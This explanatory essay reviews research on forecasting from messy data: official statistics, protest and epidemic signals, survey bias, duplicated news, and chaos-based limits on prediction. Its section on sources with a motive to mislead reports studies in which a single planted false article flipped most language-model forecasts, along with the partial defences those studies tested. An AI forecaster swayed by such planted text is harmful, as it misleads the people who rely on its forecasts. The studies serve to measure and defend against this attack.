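According to O'Keeffe and Petrova, the Blue Chip panel's forecasts made at the end of the quarter were closer to the latest revised GDP figures than the BEA's first estimate was. The BEA builds its first estimate from incomplete data, so that estimate is also partly a forecast.

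The official figures also depend on human judgement. In early 2025, the BEA adjusted its inventory data to account for a surge in imported medicines. GDPNow normally uses the Census Bureau's raw data to predict inventory revisions, and it predicted a revised figure of $97 billion, but the BEA published $160 billion. Higgins attributes much of the error to adjustments that his model could not predict.

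### Protest warnings from open sources

Official statistics are slow, so researchers have long tried to get earlier warnings from news and social media. One of the most thorough early tests was EMBERS, a system that forecast strikes, marches and other civil unrest in ten Latin American countries from November 2012. IARPA, which also ran the tournament that produced the superforecasters, funded it. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) reports that the system ran around the clock, taking in about 15 gigabytes of data and issuing about 40 warnings a day.

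EMBERS collected tweets, news, blogs, Facebook event pages, exchange rates and other public data. Software identified the places and people in each text and converted phrases such as "tomorrow" into dates. Five models then made predictions. One searched for calls to protest that mentioned a future date. Another started with a few words such as "march" and repeatedly added terms that appeared alongside them on Twitter, which is how it detected Venezuelan protests about a shortage of toilet paper. A third used only the record of recent protests. The last stage removed duplicate warnings and suppressed weak ones.

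Each warning gave a date, a city, the group that would protest, the reason and a probability. The system emailed it to IARPA, and analysts at MITRE, an independent research organisation, checked it against protests reported in newspapers. Precision is the share of warnings that matched a protest, and recall is the share of protests that matched a warning. Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, report these results:

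| | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average lead time | 3.9 days | 7.5 days | 9.8 days |
| Precision | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Brier score of the stated probabilities | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Brier score if every probability had equalled the precision | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

These figures overstate how well the warnings predicted protests. Lead time runs from the warning to the newspaper report of the protest, so a warning issued after the protest could still count. The basic rules also let a warning match any protest in the same country within seven days of the predicted date. The ten countries had hundreds of protests a month, so many vague warnings would have matched one.

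The last two rows compare the system's probabilities with a single number used for every warning, and the single number scores better in every column. Nobody could have known that number exactly in advance, but a constant forecast should be easy to beat. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that warnings with higher probabilities came true more often, so EMBERS had some discrimination but poor calibration, which is easier to fix than poor discrimination.

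A better test of the live data is to compare EMBERS with a forecast based on protest rates over the past three months. MITRE gave each forecast up to four points for getting the date, place, group and reason right. EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher than the baseline under the basic matching rules, and 1.0 higher when the predicted city had to be within 300 kilometres of the actual one. Its advantage was largest in months of major unrest, while in ordinary months the two did about equally well.

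Muthiah and colleagues also tested the system with only one kind of source. Using only social media, the freshest source, cut lead time by 55% and recall by 14%. Using only news and blogs raised lead time by 30% but cut recall by 33%. Organisers often announced protests in traditional media well in advance, while social media revealed protests that nobody had announced.

Some of EMBERS's errors came from how it processed data rather than from a lack of data. It failed to predict the size of a huge Mexican protest on 1 December 2014, probably in part because people wrote the date as the hashtag "#1Dmx", which its software couldn't interpret. Before the large Brazilian protests of March 2015, the developers had switched to new date-reading software and adapted the software's Spanish rules for Portuguese by simply translating them. It then missed many dates.

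### Epidemics and company earnings

EMBERS also forecast disease, partly from Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from web searches and later became a standard example of misleading data. *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* (2021), by McDonald and colleagues, tested such signals more carefully. They started with a simple model that predicted US case rates from recent case rates. They then added one of five indicators, drawn from medical insurance claims, online symptom surveys and Google searches, using the data as they stood at the time of each forecast.

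All five indicators improved accuracy overall. The gains were generally largest when cases were flat or falling, although an early warning is most valuable when cases are rising. The search-based indicator was the exception and seemed especially helpful when cases were rising.

New data can also make people's long-term forecasts worse. Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard studied stock analysts in *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?* (2024). Their main test used social media posts about shares, a type of "alternative data", which means data from sources other than company accounts and official statistics. Analysts with more exposure to these data made more informative short-term earnings forecasts but less informative long-term ones.

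The extra data can't have raised the lowest error an analyst could achieve at long horizons, since the analyst could always ignore them. Dessaint and his colleagues propose attention as the explanation. Alternative data are mostly about the near future and make short-term research easier, so analysts spend more of their time on it and less on the long term. A machine with the capacity to do both kinds of research needn't neglect the long term, but one limited to a fixed amount of work per question might.

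### What language models add

Language models can take in news and numbers together, which should help when something changes before the statistics show it. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) survey research on such forecasting, including work on finance and health, in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. They consider text most valuable in cases such as policy announcements and outbreak reports, which can change the outlook before any numerical data change.

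The evidence that this improves accuracy is mixed. Xu, Tang and colleagues conclude that research has not shown that language models extend numerical series more accurately than specialised forecasting models. They cite one study that removed the language model from several forecasting systems and found that accuracy stayed the same or improved. They also warn that text-based forecasts can require much more computing without being more accurate or better calibrated. It may be sensible to use a specialised model for the numerical forecast and a language model to find relevant information missing from the numerical data.

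This could help in cases like the import surge of early 2025. A language model could have used news reports about tariffs to identify why companies were importing so much, and suggested discounting the import figures, as O'Keeffe and Petrova did by hand. But a backtest on that quarter would prove little if the model's training text included articles from after April 2025, because those articles might have reported the actual GDP figure.

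## How large data sets mislead

Averaging many records cancels errors that differ from one record to the next, but not an error that all the records share. Large data sets often have a shared error because their records come from people who happened to respond, search or publish, not from a random sample. Adding records then makes the average look more certain without bringing it closer to the truth.

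### Who gets recorded

Suppose a researcher wants the average of something over a whole population, such as the share of adults who have had a vaccine, but has records for only a fraction f of them. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error is

average of the records − true average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

The first term, ρ, is the correlation between the quantity and being recorded (1 for people with a record, 0 for everyone else). The middle term depends on how much of the population is missing. σ is the standard deviation of the quantity, which measures how much people differ on it.

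The proof starts from the fact that the error equals the covariance between the quantity and an indicator that is 1 for recorded cases and 0 for the rest, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the indicator's standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the formula. It holds however the records came about, as long as the recorded values are correct.

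The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample that would be as accurate as the data in hand. From the formula, it is roughly

f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ².

With 250,000 records from 250 million people, f is 0.001. If ρ is only 0.01, the effective sample size is about 0.001 × 10,000, or 10.

If half of these people are vaccinated, σ is 0.5 and the error is 15.8 percentage points, so the records show 65.8% instead of 50%. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.5/√250,000, or 0.2 points. When so few people respond, even a correlation of 0.01 means that vaccinated people respond nearly twice as often as the rest (about 13 in 10,000 against 7). If a million people respond and that ratio stays the same, the margin of error halves to 0.1 points, but the error is still 15.8 points.

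Even a data set that covers half the population has an effective sample size of no more than 400 if ρ, the correlation between being in the data set and the quantity measured, is 0.05. Meng used a large survey on the 2016 US election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. At that level, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

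Researchers can't estimate ρ from the records alone, because the records don't include the people who were left out. Splitting the data in half and comparing the halves doesn't help either, since both halves have the same bias. Researchers need an outside benchmark, such as an election result or a small random sample. Meng advises giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than their size alone would justify.

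### Three surveys of vaccination

COVID-19 vaccination was a rare case with such a benchmark, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected dose counts from the states. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the CDC's figures for adults who had received a first dose.

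| Survey | Typical number of responses | Error in mid-May 2021 | Weighted by education and race? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points | No |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a round | 14 points | Yes |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a round | 4.2 points | Yes |

In April 2021, the Facebook survey had an effective sample size of less than 10. Its 95% confidence intervals were too narrow to see on a chart and far from the CDC's figure. The intervals of the smallest survey, Axios-Ipsos, contained the CDC's figure in 10 of its 11 rounds.

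The Facebook survey recruited active users of the site. People with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of US adults. In the Census survey, 39% of this group were vaccinated, compared with 67% of people with postgraduate degrees. The Census survey adjusted for education and race, but its vaccination estimate was still 14 percentage points too high. Weighting corrects only for traits that the survey measures, and within each group, people who answer surveys may also be more likely to get vaccinated.

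The CDC's count was uncertain because some states reported late, but even a 10% error in it would explain less than half of the 17-point gap. The surveys were also unreliable for trends, because their errors grew from a few points in January.

The Facebook survey's designers had warned against relying on its point estimates and meant it mainly for comparisons over time and between places. A biased source can still help a forecaster who has official figures to compare it with. For their COVID-19 model, for example, McDonald and colleagues used past data to estimate how symptom surveys related to case rates. This works as long as the relationship stays the same.

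### A proxy that drifted

Google Flu Trends is the best-known case of such a relationship changing. It used the frequency of selected Google searches to estimate the share of visits to US doctors that were for influenza-like illness. The CDC publishes that share one to three weeks late, so Google's estimate was a nowcast.

The system missed the 2009 influenza pandemic. According to BigDATAwire (2014), it later overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011, and by more than 50% in both the 2011–12 and 2012–13 seasons. At the peak of the second season, its estimate was twice the CDC's figure.

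Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that three-week-old CDC data were a better guide to current flu levels than Google Flu Trends. They blamed "algorithm dynamics" and "big data hubris". The first meant that Google kept changing its search engine, which probably altered what people searched for. The second was the decision to leave out past CDC reports and seasonal patterns. The choice of search terms was also unreliable, because many terms rise every winter whether or not they relate to flu. Google's engineers had to remove some about high-school basketball by hand.

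A close fit to past seasons did not reveal these faults, but regular comparison with CDC reports would have. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, a follow-up by the same team, reports that the system's errors carried over from week to week and varied with the season. Because the errors followed a pattern, they could have been predicted and subtracted. Outside researchers had trouble finding their cause because Google never published the raw data.

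*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) presents ARGO, a replacement that makes these corrections automatically. Every week, ARGO takes in the latest CDC report and is refitted to the previous two years of data. It weights each search term separately and drops those that add nothing, keeping about 14 out of 100 in a typical week. It also uses flu levels from the same season in earlier years.

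Yang and colleagues reconstructed what each method would have estimated between March 2009 and July 2015. The table shows each method's typical error as a multiple of the error from repeating the CDC's figure from the previous week.

| Method | Whole period | 2012–13 season |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Google Flu Trends plus the last three CDC figures | 0.91 | 1.28 |
| Last three CDC figures only | 0.96 | 1.19 |
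| Repeating the last CDC figure | 1 | 1 |
| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 4.45 |

So the searches did contain useful information, but Google's single index captured it poorly. Some of ARGO's advantage comes from the seasonal data, which the other methods in the table lack.

Refitting a model can correct a drift only after it appears in official figures. The flu-tracking model ARGO underestimated the first week of the 2009 pandemic, then shifted weight from past flu levels to searches. In the 2012–13 season, an unprecedented surge in searches made ARGO miss the peak by a week, while Google Flu Trends missed it by about four weeks.

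Google closed Flu Trends in 2015. Since then, researchers have mostly used digital signals to supplement other data, as McDonald and colleagues did in their COVID-19 model. Researchers have recently begun testing whether language models can detect an outbreak from news reports before case counts rise.

### Copies that look like confirmation

News articles can also share an error, because many of them repeat a single report. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and a source that is right 65% of the time reports that it will happen. Two other outlets reprint the report. The correct forecast is still 65%, with an expected Brier score of 0.228. A forecaster who treats the three articles as independent arrives at 86%. Her expected score is 0.274, worse than if she had ignored the news and said 50%.

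*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) treats two articles as independent only if their evidence was gathered separately, such as through different interviews or measurements. Reprints, paraphrases and articles based on the same press release count once, and a summary of other outlets' coverage adds no new evidence.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared the wording of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017–2019 to measure how common copying is. At least 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher, because the sample held only 28% of the collection and so left out many of the matching articles. In 150 matched pairs, the most common causes were news-agency stories (52 pairs) and outlets with the same owner (40). Another 27 pairs were false matches caused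 by shared text such as login pages.

Comparing the wording of articles catches ordinary reprints but misses rewrites. It linked 92% of lightly edited copies to their originals, but when three language models each rewrote 200 articles, it linked none of the rewrites. Checking whether a later article mentions any new people or places works much better on machine rewrites, but it identified only 17% of real articles that drew on the same source in other ways.

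Metales and colleagues also tested whether language models treat copies as confirmation. They showed four models reports of false claims about invented people, so the models had no other information about them. The table gives the share of claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
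| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Three copies with the note should have the same effect as one report, but they did not for any model. The note had no effect on the two small models. It had too strong an effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rejected everything and, in a matching test with true claims, rejected nearly all of those too.

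These are fairly old models, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models discount exact repetitions. But *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models checking medical claims gave too much credit to several papers about the same clinical trial, even though they could recognise the connection.

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested this on four recent models in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, using made-up problems whose correct probabilities they could calculate. Each problem had two sources that each gave three reports, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. Three matching reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.7 if the correlation is 0.3, and one if they are copies.

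When the reports' errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly, and their average squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044 because they had discarded useful reports. For Claude Haiku 5.5, that distance rose by 0.030 in the same case and fell by 0.030 when the reports were copies. The instruction is therefore safe only when the reports are copies, and someone has to trace them to find out. Medical reviewers who follow the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide, link all the reports of one study but keep any useful information each one adds.

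### Sources with a motive to mislead

Some people gain when a forecast changes. A trader, for example, might profit from a false story about a company. Fabricated press releases moved share prices even before language models existed. AI forecasters that search the open web can pick up false stories like these.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions about share prices and questions from prediction markets. They gave each model a few news passages, one of which was false and supported a particular answer. Among forecasts that had pointed the other way, 82% switched on the share-price questions and 74% on the prediction-market questions. Some forecasts change whenever a model is run twice, but without a false article the figures were only 17% and 5%.

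Forecasters that searched more thoroughly were more likely to find the false article. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading AI forecasting systems from their published descriptions and let them search an archive containing the article. On the share-price questions, the systems found it in about 90% of runs, compared with 17% for a forecaster that searched once. On political questions, 63% of opposing forecasts switched sides in one system and 74% in the other, compared with 31% for the single-search forecaster.

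The archives held only a few thousand passages each, so a false article competed with far fewer texts than it would on the open web. But Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found a similar problem with 17.4 million articles, using small open models and 500 questions from ForecastBench. Their best forecaster's Brier score worsened from 0.18 to 0.37 when they added five false articles per question. The forecasts were almost the same whether they attributed the false articles to a major news agency or to an obscure site.

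Genuine news also made these small models' forecasts worse. One model's score worsened from 0.159 without news to 0.250 with it, because its probabilities tended to rise with the number of articles it read, whatever they contained. Only 15% of the events happened, so always forecasting 15% would have scored better, at 0.127. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) also tested small models and found that giving them every news update instead of only the latest brought no consistent improvement and often made their revisions worse.

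Average accuracy may not reveal that someone is manipulating a forecaster. On Zhang and Stadie's share-price questions, the models were right 48% of the time without false articles and 52% with them. When the false article pointed the wrong way, accuracy fell from 50% to 15%, but when it happened to point the right way, accuracy rose from 46% to 86%. The two effects cancelled out partly because the models had no skill on these questions even without the false articles. A skilled forecaster would lose accuracy to false articles, as Lu and Zhang's did.

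Asking the model whether an article is false doesn't solve the problem either. Four of the models flagged 98% of the false articles, but also 46% of the genuine ones. A model can't check an event that happened after its training cutoff, so real and invented news can look equally unfamiliar. It can check whether the figures in an article make sense, but it may not do so while forecasting. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) found that six models could spot made-up statistics when asked about them directly, but gave impossible confidence intervals as much weight as valid ones when combining several sources.

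Software that looks for machine-written text is a poor way to find false reports, since both people and machines can write true or false ones. The detector that Zhang and Stadie tried flagged only about a third of the false share-price articles as unusual, and few of the others.

A lack of corroborating reports is a more useful warning sign. One of the rebuilt systems had a final supervisor step that reviewed the forecasts of ten separate agents. In 29% of the runs with a false article, the supervisor flagged that the event appeared in only one report or was missing from other coverage. But it could replace the agents' average only when it was highly confident, so these doubts rarely changed the forecast.

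Zhang and Stadie also tested two defences. Removing every passage the model judged false reduced the share of forecasts that switched sides from 74% to 23%, but it also removed 34% of the genuine passages. For the second defence, they divided the archive into eight parts, made a forecast from each and took the median, so one false article could affect only one forecast. This reduced switching from 82% to 14%. A determined adversary could still get past either defence, or both together. The second defence also requires control of the archive, which a system that searches the open web doesn't have.

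Lu and Zhang protected their forecaster from unfamiliar sites, without making it less accurate, by restricting its search to known publishers. This protection fails if someone can fake a publisher's name. They recommend verifying the source of each article outside the model, for example with digitally signed news feeds, and checking that supporting reports have independent origins. A signature confirms only who published a story, so a reputable outlet can still repeat a false one.

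## What stays unpredictable however much is measured

Checking sources protects a forecaster from false data, but even accurate data can't make everything predictable. Every measurement has some error, and in some systems even a tiny error grows until the forecast is useless. Some events also depend on things that haven't happened when the forecast is made, so no sensor could have recorded them.

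### How errors grow

A system has sensitive dependence on initial conditions if two nearly identical starting states soon lead to very different outcomes. Scientists call such systems chaotic, although they can follow exact rules with no randomness at all. While an error is still small, it typically grows exponentially:

error after time t = initial error × e^(Lt)

L is the growth rate. Setting the error equal to the largest one the forecaster can tolerate, and solving for t, shows how far ahead she can usefully predict:

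t ≈ (1/L) × ln(tolerated error / initial error)

Better measurement extends a forecast only slightly, because the time gained grows with the logarithm of the precision. If errors double every day, as they roughly do at first in weather forecasts, measuring ten times as precisely adds 3.3 days, and measuring a million times as precisely adds 20 days. Tolerating an error ten times as large also adds only 3.3 days. Beyond the forecast's range, the forecaster knows little more than how often each outcome occurs in the long run, so the lowest error she can achieve is close to that of someone with no current data.

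Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, analyses a simplified pinball table. Three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm, stand 5 cm apart on a flat, frictionless board, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them. If the ball's path is off by a tiny distance of x cm, the ball hits the curved disk at a point where the surface is tilted differently by at least x/2 radians. Reflection doubles this difference, so the ball leaves in a direction that is off by at least x radians. After another 5 cm, its path is off by at least 5x cm.

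So the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows to at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next one. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can plan about three bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine bounces.

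Heninger argues that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a law of quantum physics, rules out planning any further. That seems wrong for something as heavy as a pinball, because for an 80-gram ball the principle becomes important only at around 10⁻¹⁷ metres. But even measuring the ball's position that precisely, a ten-million-fold gain, would add only about ten bounces to the plan.

### Would a superintelligence predict much better?

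*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a paper from the AI conference FLAIRS, argues that a superintelligence, usually defined as a machine far more intelligent than any person, might predict only slightly better than people do. The paper treats intelligence as the ability to predict the future and plan for it. It concludes that, because many natural and social systems are chaotic, enormous gains in knowledge would let the machine predict only modestly further ahead.

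The paper's main simulation repeatedly squares the current value and subtracts 1.9. A starting value of 0.5 gives −1.65, and the sequence never repeats. With an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰, predictions stayed within 50% of the true value for 49 steps. Reducing the error a millionfold extended this to 74 steps, or 1.5 times as far. A second simulation followed three bodies attracting one another by gravity. Improving the precision from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻³⁵ metres, about the smallest length that has physical meaning, extended the useful forecast from 1,865 to 10,394 seconds, or 5.6 times as far.

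The mathematics is sound, but the ratio of 1.5 depends on starting with ten-digit precision, which few social statistics have. If the initial error is 0.1, the formula gives a limit of about 4 steps. A millionfold improvement in precision adds the same 25 steps as before, but this raises the limit to about 29 steps, seven times the original.

The growth rate matters even more, and the paper doesn't measure it for any human system. It lists economics and population dynamics among the fields whose models can be chaotic, but chaotic systems vary widely in how long they stay predictable. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) estimates that errors in predicting groups of neurons grow substantially in less than a second. The corresponding time for the slow churning of rock inside the Earth is probably at least 100,000 years, so chaos there hardly limits human forecasts.

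*Limits of the Technological Singularity* ends by suggesting that accurate predictions of human events may be impossible beyond "a few minutes, hours or days". That is hard to reconcile with the superforecasters' accuracy 300 days before an event. Much of other forecasters' error came from making poor use of information they already had, and a machine could reduce that error without measuring anything more precisely.

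The paper's second argument concerns the number of possible futures a planner must search. In its test, the chess program Stockfish examined different numbers of positions in 100 half-finished games. Stockfish was about as likely to find the best move after examining 2²³ positions as after 2³⁰, which is 128 times as many. Examining more positions therefore brought little benefit, though a different search method could still help. The paper mentions that AlphaZero, which used a neural network to judge positions, decisively beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match.

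### Working around chaos

A forecaster often needs only an average or a range. In the simulation with 1.9, nobody can predict the thousandth value from a rough starting measurement, but it will lie between −2 and 2. An insurer can set premiums without knowing which houses will burn. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might predict them better than people can. But in more complicated systems, they add, the statistics can themselves change chaotically or depend on how the system started, so averages can be as hard to predict as single events.

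In competition, a machine that predicts only slightly better than people could also beat them most of the time. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* concedes that a machine able to predict share prices five seconds sooner than its rivals could dominate trading. It also estimates that a chess player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, wins 60–70% of games.

An agent that can act doesn't have to predict everything. Professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that return it to them, avoiding the disks where they can't control it. An agent can also steer a chaotic system by repeatedly measuring and correcting it. In the simulation with 1.9, errors grow about 16-fold in five steps, so an agent that corrects the value every five steps needs measurements only about 16 times finer than the error it can tolerate, and it can keep doing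 this indefinitely. The agent needs constant contact with the system and some way of influencing it, and rivals may be pushing the system in other directions.

AI Impacts argues that because the brain is partly chaotic, even a perfect copy would stop matching the original's neural activity within about a second, and that this would make people harder to manipulate. But a manipulator doesn't need to predict every neuron, because a message that persuades six people in ten is useful even if nobody knows which six. AI Impacts accepts that much of human behaviour is predictable, either because chaos doesn't affect it or because its statistics are stable. Markets may also be hard to predict, because traders look for patterns and, by acting on them, make them disappear.

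The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones, because detailed prediction fails over long periods and people fall back on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that finding good rules of thumb also takes intelligence, and that leaders may need other qualities, such as charisma, which would explain the same data. The Swedish comparison is weak evidence because it shows who holds these jobs, not how much intelligence improves their decisions.

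### The two-week weather limit

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar limit of about two weeks on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues. The limit is an extrapolation from an early computer model of the atmosphere, in which errors doubled every five days.

In 1969 Edward Lorenz gave a deeper reason to expect a limit. Small errors in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones, because small swirls of air change faster than large weather systems. Suppose an error takes one day to spread from swirls 100 km across to swirls 200 km across, and each smaller doubling takes two-thirds as long as the next larger one. All the smaller steps together then take at most two days, so measuring ever smaller swirls can never extend the forecast by more than that. With a constant growth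 rate, by contrast, each tenfold gain in precision would extend the forecast by the same amount. Meteorologists often reserve the name "butterfly effect" for the faster growth of smaller errors.

Later simulations changed the estimated limit somewhat. Vonich and Hakim cite 15 to 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them. Averaging an ensemble of forecasts can preserve some skill out to about 23 days.

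Their own study reached 33 days. They ran the neural network GraphCast forward from ERA5's estimate of the atmosphere at a given moment and compared the result with the weather that followed. They then worked backwards through the network to find small changes to the starting state that would have reduced the error. They repeated this many times, lengthening the period to be matched from two days to 14. They did this for 732 starting times in 2020 and continued to 32 days for 61 of them.

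Ten days ahead, the average squared error was 86% lower than with the original starting states, and all 732 forecasts improved by at least 77%. With the 32-day adjustments, forecasts of large pressure patterns remained useful for 27.5 days and showed detectable skill for 33. The changes to the starting states were no larger than the usual errors in such estimates.

These were hindcasts, meaning forecasts of past weather, and Vonich and Hakim used the weather they were predicting to correct the starting states. A real forecaster doesn't have that weather yet, so she could use only the part of the correction that is the same on most days, such as stronger rising air near the equator. Vonich and Hakim tried adding the average correction to every starting state, which reduced the error by only 1–2%. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to find the better starting states in real time.

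Some of the improvement also came from compensating for GraphCast's own mistakes. In a chaotic model, a tiny change to the starting state can alter everything that follows, so someone who knows the actual outcome can search for a change that produces it, whether or not that change makes the starting state more accurate. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the same starting states to another neural network, Pangu-Weather. Four days ahead, the error fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse.

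If the adjustments had only corrected errors in ERA5, they should have helped both models about equally. The test was somewhat unfair to Pangu-Weather, though. It takes one snapshot of the atmosphere where GraphCast takes two, it doesn't use vertical wind or rainfall, and its finer grid meant that Vonich and Hakim had to interpolate the data. The 21% is still evidence that some of the adjustments did correct errors in ERA5.

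### Are the AI models missing the butterfly?

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI weather models generally do not reproduce the fast growth of small errors. They trace this to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. A network can learn the average effect of those motions on large weather systems without learning how errors in them spread.

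Researchers compared the official versions of Pangu-Weather, which advance the forecast by different lengths of time at each step. In the version with 24-hour steps, small errors grew slowly and forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. In the version with one-hour steps, small errors grew much faster, as in a physics-based model, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the cause, since the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and each step adds some error. Experiments with a much simpler chaotic system gave similar results. Networks trained on every variable at the finest time step showed error growth like the butterfly effect, but predicted the large-scale variables about seven times worse than networks trained on coarse data.

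*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four newer ensemble models, using one starting date. The clearest failure was in NeuralGCM, which combines physics with machine learning. Its ensemble members began with very small differences at scales of about 400 km, and these didn't grow as they should have. The other three models began with differences already near their maximum at that scale, so the test is less informative about them.

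Vonich and Hakim found that GraphCast also lacks the initial burst of error growth, so the 33 days may be a property of GraphCast and not of the atmosphere. They point out that their hindcasts matched the real weather, not just another run of the model, and suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather systems less than Lorenz thought. That is possible, but they fitted the starting states to the real weather, which makes a match much less surprising. A convincing test would be to find such starting states without using later weather data. Until someone does, two weeks remains a reasonable practical limit for day-by-day forecasts, though it now seems less likely to be a fundamental one. The 33-day result also covers only large weather systems, because GraphCast's grid was too coarse to represent individual storms.

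### Predicting a child's life

No known equations describe how a child's life unfolds, so researchers can't calculate how fast errors in predicting it grow. They have instead tested how much a very detailed record helps. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which used a study of children born in large US cities around 2000. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), 160 teams used data on more than 4,000 families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

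The teams had 12,942 variables, from household income to teachers' reports. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best model of grades reached an R² of 0.19 on children whose data weren't used to build it. This means its squared error was 19% lower than if it had predicted the average grade for everyone, and its typical error was only 10% smaller. Across the six outcomes, the best entries were only modestly better than a simple model with four variables chosen by an expert.

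To check whether the Challenge had happened to pick six hard outcomes, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The most predictable outcomes were mostly ones that change slowly, such as height (0.62), household income (0.53) and whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63).

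Complex models did little better than simple ones. Cantrell and colleagues also fitted a model with a single variable for each outcome, and the complex models' median gain over it was 0.01. Among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, the gain was 0.06. The gain for height at 15 was 0.29, but a model with just two variables, the child's sex and height at nine, did as well as the complex one.

Combined measures were easier to predict than single answers (median R² of 0.06 versus 0.02), probably because some of the noise in individual answers cancels out. This fits the point about averages in chaotic systems, but an R² of 0.06 is still very low.

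### Unmeasured and unmeasurable

Low scores alone don't show whether the information was missing or the models failed to use it. Lundberg and colleagues call the lowest achievable error "irreducible error" and any error above it "learning error". To look for causes, they interviewed 40 families, choosing many whose children's grades (on a scale of 1 to 4) were far from the best model's predictions.

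| Child | Predicted | Actual | What the data lacked | Could a survey by age nine have recorded it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He spent one term of online school in the basement, playing video games | No, it hadn't happened |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour got her ready for school, and her grandparents provided support | Yes, but nobody asked |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | How bad her relationship with her mother was | Partly, but the lowest answer on offer was "not very close" |

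A better survey could have recorded Lola's helpful neighbour and helped with predictions for her and Hennessey, but no survey of Charles at age nine could have recorded that he would spend a term in the basement at 15. Another child, Bella, began to struggle after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. A survey might have shown that her father was at higher risk of dying, but not that he would die.

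The interviews can't measure how much of the error each cause explains. Families explained the grades after the fact, and an explanation that fits one child may not improve predictions for others. Many children with helpful neighbours still get poor grades. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions.

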